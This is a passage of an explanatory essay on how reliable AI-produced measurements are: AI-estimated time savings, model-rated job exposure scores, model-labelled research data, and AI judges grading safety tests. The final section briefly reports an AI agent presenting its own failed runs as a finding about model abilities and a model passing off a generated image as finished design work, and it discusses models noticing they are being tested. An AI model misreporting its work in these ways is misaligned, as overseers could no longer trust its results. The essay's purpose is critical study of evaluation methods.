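Anthropic lists randomised trials that found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one that found lost time. It suggests that the trials may have included work that the conversations leave out, or may have tested weaker models. Both explanations are plausible, and researchers would have to time the whole job to distinguish between them. In a note on the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026) says this requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, using screen recordings or detailed logs.

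### METR's transcripts

In February 2026 Amy Deng of METR replaced one of the two estimates with something closer to a measurement. Deng collected 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff had produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Deng calculated the time spent with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting every window in which the person typed a message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person was running. The method is still rough, because it counts one short message as ten minutes and leaves out half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing a message.

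Deng used OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense each transcript and GPT-5 to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. Deng told GPT-5 to allow no time for failed or abandoned work, or for setting up agents. The resulting factors for the seven people ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 once Deng allowed for day-to-day variation.

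Five staff members supplied 34 estimates to check GPT-5 against, 26 of them for their own transcripts. GPT-5 was typically within a factor of two to three of their estimates, and the log correlation was 0.83. Deng compares this with the 0.46 from Anthropic's software test, but that test checked Claude against tracked times rather than people's estimates. If the staff and GPT-5 misjudge the same tasks in the same way, that shared error raises Deng's correlation.

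GPT-5 usually estimated longer times than the people did, and Deng offers several reasons. The model tended to count a task as a success if the user left without complaining. It read each transcript separately, so it missed cases where a later session undid or repeated the work. Staff also mostly do tasks they specialise in, and finish them faster than a generic experienced engineer would.

Deng also asked several staff members, after a day's work, how many times faster Claude Code had made them. Each gave a lower figure than Deng had calculated for them. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them. If these staff did the same, the true factors would be lower still. But METR's staff know about that trial and may have lowered their answers to compensate.

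For these reasons Deng calls the factors a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the staff became. Omissions can also understate AI's benefit. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while most of the others ran little more than one. A trial in which people do one task at a time, with or without AI, would miss any real gain from running several agents at once.

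### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The most extreme transcript that Deng examined had a factor of 196. The user typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification, and GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes (about 13 hours) by hand. Even if that estimate is right, the user saved 13 hours only if they would otherwise have spent that time comparing the tools.

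People often use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. One METR staff member reviewed eight of their own code changes and judged that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken unaided. In Anthropic's 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers, as summarised by the publisher O'Reilly, 27% of AI-assisted work would not have been done without AI. Some of this extra work is valuable, but some is work nobody had thought worth the trouble. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has reduced the effort, and it adds much less value than the time saved would suggest.

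A note by METR (2026) uses an example to show how much the choice of tasks can matter. An engineer spends four hours a day on documents that take an hour each and four hours on code changes that take five hours each, finishing an average of four documents and 0.8 of a code change per day. If AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour, the engineer finishes four documents and four code changes in the same eight hours.

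The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer does it 67% faster. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so on that work the engineer is 200% faster. To compare the value of the two days, METR assumes for illustration that a day is worth the square root of the number of documents times the number of code changes:

√(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 2.24

The engineer's work is therefore worth 124% more. METR shows that, if people divide their time sensibly, the gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new ones. Transcripts record only the new tasks, so an estimate based on them falls at the top of that range. It can exceed the range because transcripts also leave out work done without AI. For example, if someone spends four hours coding at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten, the factor for the whole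 day is 2.5.

METR makes the same objection to Anthropic's 80% figure. Anthropic sorted the conversations using O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and treated the median saving as typical of each task. Claude may well translate a paragraph five times faster than a person would, but O*NET's translation task also covers legal documents and scientific works, and people bring Claude the pieces they expect it to handle well. The objection would hold even if Claude's time estimates were perfect.

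### Asking the workers

Surveys don't need an AI model to judge how much time was saved, and they can ask about the value of the work instead of the time. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly programmers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more value they produced, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR would expect this gap between speed and value if people had taken on extra, less important work.

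METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff were more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may also do different work or have overcorrected. Seven respondents answered "ten times" or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

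The highest recent figure comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then an internal model, as they would have without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. In November 2025, heavy users at Anthropic had reported a median twofold gain, according to a post that wunan quotes on the forum LessWrong. METR notes that fewer than 20 people answered that earlier survey, so the rise from two to four is weak evidence of a trend.

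Outsiders have tried to interpret the fourfold claim. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives its author's impression that well-informed employees would put the speedup closer to 1.5 than to 4. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's report that its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as before. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. If AI also writes code that is 1.83 times as wordy, a rough figure from METR's early-2025 trial, the estimate drops to around 2. Kwa's central guess is 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

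The latest estimate instead measures how much faster an AI company is improving its models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

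| Source | What the figure describes | Estimate for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output per researcher, by their own account | About 4 times |
| Redwood Research | Speedup in labour that well-informed staff would report, in the author's impression | Closer to 1.5 than 4 times |
| Kwa | Output per researcher, inferred from the amount of code | About 2.5 times |
| METR | Pace at which the company's models improve | About 2 times |

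The last row is consistent with the first because progress on models also depends on computing power, so researchers could each produce four times as much while the models improved only twice as fast. METR also tentatively attributes only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But the first three rows differ by a factor of more than two, even though they describe roughly the same thing, and none of them is based on timing anyone's work.

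### When a biased estimate is still useful

Despite its faults, the method covers work that trials can't. A trial might cover a few hundred tasks in one occupation, while Anthropic's conversations came from teachers, lawyers, managers and many others. The transcripts already exist, and nobody has to give up AI to create a comparison group, a requirement that undermined METR's second developer trial. Deng also thinks that 34 labels and errors of a factor of two to three are good enough to tell a tenfold saving from no saving or a hundredfold one.

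Comparisons over time may be more trustworthy than any single figure, because a constant bias cancels out. Suppose a judging model's estimate of the time people would have needed without AI is always twice the true time, and the resulting speedup factor rises from 4 to 6 in a year. The true factor rose from 2 to 3, also an increase of 50%. The bias does not cancel if the factors are converted to percentages of time saved. The estimated saving rose by 8 percentage points, from 75% to 83%, while the true saving rose by 17 points, from 50% to 67%.

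Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applied this idea to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each of 7,524 code changes. Epoch took the middle estimate for each change and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors by day. In the third quarter of 2025, 0.7% of these daily totals were at least 24 hours. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 8.2%.

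The three models ranked the changes by size in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch had no tracked times to show which model was closest, and all three could be too high. If the middle estimate is twice the true time, a "24-hour" day is 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. The rise from 0.7% to 8.2% is harder to attribute to inflated estimates, because the same three models produced the estimates for the whole period.

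The rise could still be exaggerated if the bias grew as engineers used more AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added more lines of code when they could use AI (Kwa reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.6 times as many). If code for the same job has become longer, a model that reads it may give a higher estimate of the work involved. Epoch told its models that the number of lines is a weak guide to effort, which should reduce this problem, but it did not test by how much. Epoch also treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

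Changing the judging model can make earlier and later results impossible to compare. If researchers replaced a model that gives low estimates with one that gives estimates 2.5 times as high, a factor of 3 would become 7.5 without any change in how people worked. Models go out of date within months, so studies that run for years will eventually have to switch. The new model may well be more accurate, as Anthropic found when it compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its predecessor, but the switch still causes a jump in the series.

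Changes in the data can have the same effect. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) changed how it samples conversations and began reporting products separately. People also spend more time checking as they hand more work to agents, so a method based only on transcripts will miss a growing part of the time the work takes.

When the model that makes the estimates changes, researchers can have the old and new models both estimate the time saved in the same old transcripts, then rescale the series by the difference. The other problems require new data from people. Researchers could ask a few dozen workers to log all the time they spend on a random sample of tasks, including checking the AI's work, and to say which tasks they would have done anyway. Comparing these records with the AI's estimates would show how far off the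 estimates are, and repeating the study every year would show whether the bias had changed.

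## When AI rates jobs and labels data

Transcripts only show work that people have already done with AI. To study every job in a country, including those where nobody has used a chatbot, economists instead use exposure scores, which estimate what share of a job's tasks AI could speed up. Researchers then check whether pay, hiring or employment has changed more in high-scoring jobs than in low-scoring ones. Language models often produce the scores, so the choice of model can change the result.

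### From task list to job score

Most later studies use the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The team took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from the O\*NET catalogue and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone could do this, and indirectly exposed if extra software built on the model would be needed. All other tasks are unexposed.

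In the main version of the score, a directly exposed task counts as 1, an indirectly exposed task as 0.5 and an unexposed task as 0. The job's score is the average across its tasks, and tasks that O\*NET calls "core" count twice as much as supplemental ones. Consider a job with one core task of each kind and a supplemental task that is directly exposed:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7 ≈ 0.57

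The score would be 0.43 if indirectly exposed tasks counted as zero, and 0.71 if they counted in full. Eloundou and colleagues used such scores to estimate that 80% of US workers have jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed, and that 19% have jobs in which at least half are. The scores don't predict whether AI will help these workers or replace them, or whether anyone will use it.

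Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The people were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew language models well but mostly had no experience of the jobs. There were three possible labels, and the people's labels matched GPT-4's 65.6% of the time. When the researchers reworded the rule for GPT-4, it gave the same label as before only 76% of the time.

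On the narrower question of whether a task was directly exposed, people and GPT-4 agreed on 80.8% of tasks. But each labeled only about one task in seven as directly exposed, and two raters who used that label at random equally often would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.22.

Eloundou and colleagues warned that neither set of ratings was definitive, and they used the human ratings for their main results. Many later researchers used GPT-4's ratings instead. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, still uses them as its main measure of exposure to language models. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traces the 2023 scores through academic, industry and government reports and finds that these reports often omit the original warnings.

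### The same rule with different models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rule to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across the models, a 3.6-fold difference, and pairs of models agreed on as few as 57% of the labels. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%.

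These differences changed the estimates of AI's effect on jobs. Depending on the model, Yin and colleagues found either a statistically significant fall in employment in more exposed counties or a rise too small to distinguish from zero.

Newer models might give higher scores because AI can now do more, which could explain part of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 gave the lowest average and Claude 4.5 the highest, even though both came out in 2025. They seem to interpret the question differently. For example, Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low. According to the Financial Times, GPT-4's scores still best match how people really use AI.

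The figures are also easy to misreport. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives 14% and 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's own summary, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives them as the share of occupations with high exposure. These measures can differ widely. If AI could speed up 45% of the tasks in every job, average exposure would be 45%, but no job would have more than half its tasks exposed.

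In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with British data. They combined 44 general work activities, such as reading long documents or solving problems, with 25 groups of occupations, and asked nine models to rate all 1,100 combinations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu and spanned several generations. Each model gave a probability for each level of exposure instead of choosing one label, and the threshold for exposure was a time saving of 25%. The researchers then weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own job.

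The models largely agreed on which jobs are more exposed. Rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

Both results can be true because many jobs score close to the cut-off. If one model scores three jobs at 0.30, 0.42 and 0.48, and a second model scores each job 0.10 higher, the order stays the same but the share of jobs above 0.5 rises from none to two thirds. Changing the rating rule has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues raised the required time saving from 25% to 50%, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the ranking hardly changed. A headline such as "a third of jobs are highly exposed" therefore mostly reflects the model and the threshold.

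Rerunning one model with the same prompt made little difference to the ranking. However, Skills England, a UK government agency, got significantly different scores from repeated runs when it built a skills classification. Switching between generations of Google's models changed the ranking about as much as switching between companies did. A researcher who checks a result with only the newest model from each company may therefore underestimate how much the choice of model matters.

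### One result that holds and one that doesn't

Henseke and colleagues repeated each of their analyses nine times, once with each model's scores. The first analysis covered the hourly pay of 279,709 employees. After 2022, pay in a job at the 75th percentile of exposure fell relative to pay in a job at the 25th. The fall was between 1.8% and 2.2%, and was statistically significant with all nine sets of scores, so the finding does not depend on which model rated the jobs. It doesn't show that AI lowered anyone's pay, because the pay gap between more and less exposed jobs had been narrowing since 2017.

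Job adverts gave a less stable result. Under all nine models, new adverts for the more exposed jobs fell after 2022, by about 13% over the same distance in the ranking. The researchers then allowed for a possible separate trend in jobs that people can do from home. With that adjustment, seven models gave a significant rise, of up to 18%, and two gave a fall of less than 2%. A study that used only one model could have reported growing demand for exposed workers or no change, and its readers would not have known that another model gave a different answer.

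The adjustment has this effect because exposed jobs are mostly jobs that people can do from home. The two measures correlate at 0.82, so about two thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82²) also reflects remote work. The adjustment removes that part, so the estimate depends on the remaining third, where the models' ratings agree much less. Disagreement between models accounted for about 5% of the uncertainty in the pay result and 98% in the adjusted advert result. Model-rated exposure therefore deserves more suspicion when a study controls for something that closely resembles it, even though such controls are usually a sign of careful work.

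### What averaging can't remove

An obvious response is to average several models' scores. Henseke and colleagues explain what this achieves by splitting each rating into four parts:

rating = true exposure + error common to all raters + error specific to one rater + noise

Suppose a task's true exposure is 0.30 and every model rates it 0.10 too high. Three models also have individual errors of −0.06, +0.01 and +0.05, so their ratings are 0.34, 0.41 and 0.45. Averaging the ratings gives 0.40, which cancels the individual errors but leaves the common one. Adding a hundred more models would not remove it. This is a shared error, meaning one that several models make together, so their agreement does not reveal it.

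Common reliability statistics can't detect an error that all the models share. Henseke and colleagues calculate that reliability rises from 0.75 for a single model to 0.96 for the average of all nine. But if all nine overrate writing tasks, the calculation counts the excess as a real difference between writing and other work.

Shared errors are plausible here because the models have learned from many of the same articles about which jobs AI will transform. To test for these errors, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't come from a model. Henseke and colleagues found that workers in jobs scored as more exposed to AI were more likely to report using AI software but no more likely to report using automated machinery. A sound score should produce this pattern. But workers read the same articles, and those who have heard that AI is changing their profession may be more likely to call a program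 "AI".

Records of what people do with AI avoid that problem, but they depend on who uses each platform. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, built exposure scores from the conversation logs of different AI platforms, whose users are not typical of the workforce. Changing only the platform changed the estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. Scores from one company's consumer and business products gave effects in opposite directions.

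### Why some studies find close agreement

Other researchers report much closer agreement between models than Yin and colleagues found. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) asked three models how feasible it would be to train AI to do each O\*NET task. The occupation scores from their main model correlated at about 0.97 with those from each of the other two. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) split the tasks into 99,157 smaller steps and found correlations above 0.9 between three models' occupation scores. In both studies, some models still gave higher scores overall than others.

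Yin, by contrast, says the rankings in the earlier comparison "barely correlate". The rating rule probably explains much of this difference. Under the 2023 rule, a model that estimates a 45% time saving must rate a task unexposed, while one that estimates 55% must rate it exposed. The newer studies average several finer ratings, so small disagreements between models have only a small effect on the scores. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's study, 44% of tasks also score zero because they need a physical body, and models easily agree on tasks like dishwashing. Henseke and colleagues found that one model's ratings under the 2023 rule correlated at only 0.57 with its own ratings under their rule, lower than the correlation between any two of their nine models.

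The models have probably improved as well. In *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023), scores from GPT-4 and two Chinese models correlated at only 0.19 to 0.29 for detailed occupations. The correlations were higher for broader groups of occupations, at 0.31 to 0.59, because averaging over more tasks cancels some of the disagreement.

Models that agree on today's scores can still disagree on how much those scores have changed. Dominski and colleagues relate employment to the rise in each job's exposure from the period before chatbots to the arrival of AI agents. GPT gave the highest average scores for the first stage and the lowest for the last, while Claude did the reverse, so the models disagree most about how much agents have added. This disagreement affects the comparison between jobs only if its size varies from job to job, for example if it is larger for office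 work.

### Labels on text

Social scientists also use language models to label text, for example to sort thousands of news reports by topic or mark political statements as left-wing or right-wing. They then treat the labels as data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published research, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative election manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

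The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed an effect that the human labels did not, missed one that the human labels showed, or got its direction wrong. The best models at the time, of GPT-4o's generation, led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and small models in about half. The error rate ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models classifying ideology.

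The 31% error rate overstates how often a reader would be badly misled, because it counts a change from just significant to just insignificant as an error. The rate approached 70% when the result from human labels was close to the significance threshold. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues first removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the models labelled easier texts than researchers usually have.

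Missed effects outnumbered false ones, which is what random mistakes would produce. If 50% of one group's texts and 40% of another's are hostile, and a model mislabels 15% of all texts at random, the measured rates will be 50% and 43%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, so a study just large enough to detect the true gap will often miss it. Mistakes that fall mainly on one group can instead inflate an effect or reverse it, as with the essay grader that favoured tutored students.

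Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, found both patterns with eight somewhat newer models. They first had the models rescore essays from a reading-programme trial with 5,494 young American pupils. The effect was 0.44 standard deviations with human graders' scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores, so every model understated the benefit, by a fifth to more than half. The model whose scores agreed best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

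They then tested the eight models on news items from a study of Russian state television, in which human labels showed that reports linked officials to good economic news more than to bad. Two of the models gave the opposite result, and one pair of models with opposite results disagreed on half of the items. Labelling who gets the credit for news takes more interpretation than scoring a child's essay against a rubric.

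Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Baumann and colleagues found fewer wrong conclusions with more capable models, so the rates are probably lower now. But of the variation in risk that they could explain, only 8% was due to accuracy and 21% to the type of task, so better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

Checking one model's labels against another's helps only when the two models make different mistakes. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (November 2026), a Llama model and a Gemma model sorted documents by type of event. Of 50 documents about assassinations, Llama put 9 in the category "other" and Gemma put 14 there. Across the whole collection, both models mislabeled many of the same documents.

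The choice of model also gives researchers a new way to get the answer they want. With the 18 models and a few rewordings of each prompt, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real effect, and could reverse the direction of 68% of the real effects. Researchers have always been able to try different analyses until one works, but relabelling a dataset with AI takes only minutes and leaves no trace in the published paper. Readers can be more confident in a result if the researchers named the model and prompt in a public plan beforehand or reported results from several models.

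### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Researchers can correct a model's labels without checking all of them by hand. Suppose a model rates 10,000 jobs and marks 38% as exposed. People then rate 200 of those jobs, chosen at random. The model had marked 40% of the 200 as exposed, but the people mark only 25%. The model is therefore about 15 percentage points too high, and the researchers subtract this from its result for all the jobs:

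38% − (40% − 25%) = 23%

The corrected figure is less precise than the original. How much less depends on how often the model and the people disagree about individual jobs. In the best case, the model marked every job that the people marked, plus 30 others:

| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels for 10,000 jobs | 38% | 37% to 39% |
| Human labels for 200 jobs | 25% | 19% to 31% |
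| Model labels corrected with the human sample | 23% | 18% to 28% |

The model's own interval is narrow but in the wrong place. The correction moves the estimate and makes the interval about five times as wide. The corrected interval is still a little narrower than the one from the human labels alone, so in this example the 10,000 model labels help about as much as checking another 80 jobs by hand. That advantage would disappear if the model had wrongly marked 36 jobs and missed 6 that people marked, because it would mark the same total number of jobs but disagree with people more often. Model labels save a lot of work only when they are quite accurate.

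A study that compares two groups has to correct each group separately, since the model may make different errors in each. With 200 hand-checked cases per group and the error rates above, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 7 points either way, so a real difference of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, correction methods brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

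The hand-checked cases must also be a random sample, or the researchers must adjust for how they chose them. If people check only jobs that are hard for the model to rate, the model will probably look worse than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too large.

All of this assumes that the human labels are right. *Measurement Without Random Validation Samples* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes the target as the result researchers would get from their preferred way of measuring if they had unlimited time and money, such as having experts label the data with a careful rubric. Quick ratings by contractors may fall well short of that. If experts would have marked 30% of the 200 jobs as exposed instead of 25%, the corrected figure should have been 28%. More ratings from the same contractors would only narrow the margin of error around 23%.

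People sometimes disagree about the right label. In one of the datasets that Baumann and colleagues used, agreement between people rating politeness was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers can have two people label the sample independently and repeat the correction with each person's labels. If the second person marked 32% of the 200 jobs as exposed, the corrected figure would be 30% instead of 23%, and honest researchers would report both.

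Another problem with exposure scores is that even an expert in a job can only guess how much time AI could save on a task nobody has tried with it. More human ratings would make that guess more precise, but checking whether it is right requires timing people on a sample of the tasks with and without AI.

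## When AI models grade AI safety tests

Safety researchers want to know how often a model lies, secretly acts against its user's wishes or helps with a dangerous request. A thorough test can produce thousands of long transcripts, so developers have an AI model read them and mark the bad behaviour. Human labels can correct this grader's mistakes, as they can for exposure scores. But in safety tests the grader may also be judging its own output or that of a closely related model, and the model under test may detect that it is being tested.

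### How a developer runs a test

Anthropic's broadest safety test is its automated behavioural audit, described in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. People write short descriptions of about 1,150 scenarios. An AI model called the investigator turns each one into a full test. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target uses, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model then scores the target on about 30 kinds of behaviour. Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model it tests.

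In its November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also had a judge model score how much the audited model had treated each session as a test. People did more of the work in the biology tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that report, quotes a description of an exercise in which expert teams worked on biology and chemistry problems with the model's help and graders rated their submissions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had begun asking Claude to review the safety assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section for that review.

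| Step | Who did it | Date of Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the scenario descriptions | People | April 2026 |
| Playing the user and simulating tools | Investigator model | April 2026 |
| Scoring behaviour | Judge model | April 2026 |
| Reviewing the risk assessment | Claude | August 2026 |
| Scoring signs that the target noticed the test | Judge model | November 2026 |
| Working on the biology exercise | Expert teams using the model | November 2026 |

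A model playing a person may not react as a person would. In September 2026 Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 that rarely refuses requests could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test had become too easy to be informative. The objection to simulated targets is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring results, where a developer has less reason to raise it.

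### Why use a model as the grader?

Some dangerous behaviour is rare, so a small test can miss it. If a model does something harmful in one session out of 1,000, a test with 2,300 sessions has a 90% chance of including at least one example. If people have time to read only 100 sessions, their chance of seeing an example is about 10%.

Model graders are also cheap. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports that one set of model-scored answers cost $77.81, against an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human scoring. Their speed matters because developers release models often. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after its report on Mythos 5.1. A model grader can also apply the same rubric to both versions, which makes them easier to compare, although it may make the same mistake every time.

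How well an AI model grades depends on what it has to judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes tests on freelance design projects. The centre built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, and calibrated it on earlier models, but still concluded that human judges were necessary. In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom and an attractive picture of the finished room, which it had faked with an image generator. A grader that looked only at the picture would have rated the work far too highly.

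### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. It is hard to measure because a good model may choose its own answers simply because they are better.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) deals with this by looking at questions that the grader itself answered wrongly. Suppose the grader prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and on the same questions prefers a wrong answer from a different model of similar ability 35% of the time. Only the extra 5 percentage points would be self-preference. The other 35 would occur because the grader finds these questions hard.

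Other researchers have tried different baselines. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as reference judges. This costs little, but it treats any error the three models share as the truth. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* compares answers of matched quality and subtracts the preference that other judges show for the same answers.

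Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased, and sometimes more so. Anthropic got a more reassuring result when it told its Claude models that Claude had written a transcript and checked whether their ratings rose. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the April report, the bias was below 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, but larger for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

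These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Anthropic changed only who the grader was told had written the transcript. This held quality constant, but it couldn't detect whether a grader that ignored the name would still favor Claude's familiar style.

A grader may also favour other models from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this with a fully crossed design, in which judges from each family score outputs from every family, though never their own. An invented example shows why that helps:

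| | Company A's model | Company B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from company A | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge from company B | 7.6 | 7.2 | 0.4 |

Both judges put A's model ahead, so it is probably better, but its lead is 0.4 points with the other judge and 1.0 with A's. If the judges favour their own families equally, each adds 0.3 points to its own side, and the real lead is 0.7. A study that used only A's judge would have overstated it. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier work that found family preference in graders that follow a rubric, so a rubric alone doesn't prevent it.

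Models can also prefer their own output to better human work, as Kelly Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research and design work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. None of the six met the standard. Their preference for their own output is more worrying than a preference between two similar chatbot answers, because Epoch had human grades to show which work was better.

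Meta researchers found a related pattern in academic writing. They removed sections from published computer science papers and had a model write replacements. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that model judges preferred the AI-written sections to the experts' originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers gave a judge a standard grading rubric, it scored the AI-written section higher every time. The result could partly reflect clearer prose in the AI-written sections, since an expert's version isn't always the best one.

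Epoch's tests also give a reason not to rely on a model to analyse a safety test unaided. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In a test of dangerous skills, the same mistake would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

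### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose a grader flags 3% of a model's transcripts as harmful. To estimate how many really are harmful, researchers need two facts about the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful transcripts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless transcripts that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula from 1978 that corrects for both kinds of mistake:

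true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader catches 60% of harmful transcripts and passes 99% of harmless ones, the true rate is:

(0.03 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 3.4%

With a specificity of 97.5%, it falls to 0.9%. Counting 10,000 transcripts shows why such a small change matters so much:

| Specificity | Harmful transcripts | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Total flagged |
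|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 339 | 203 | 97 | 300 |
| 97.5% | 87 | 52 | 248 | 300 |

Nearly all the transcripts are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At a specificity of 97%, false alarms alone would account for the 3% of transcripts that the grader flags. At 100%, there would be no false alarms, and the true share of harmful transcripts would be 5%, because the grader misses four in ten of them.

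Lee and colleagues show that the uncorrected figure tends to be too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. With 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the figure is too high when the true rate is below about 2.4%, because false alarms then outnumber missed cases.

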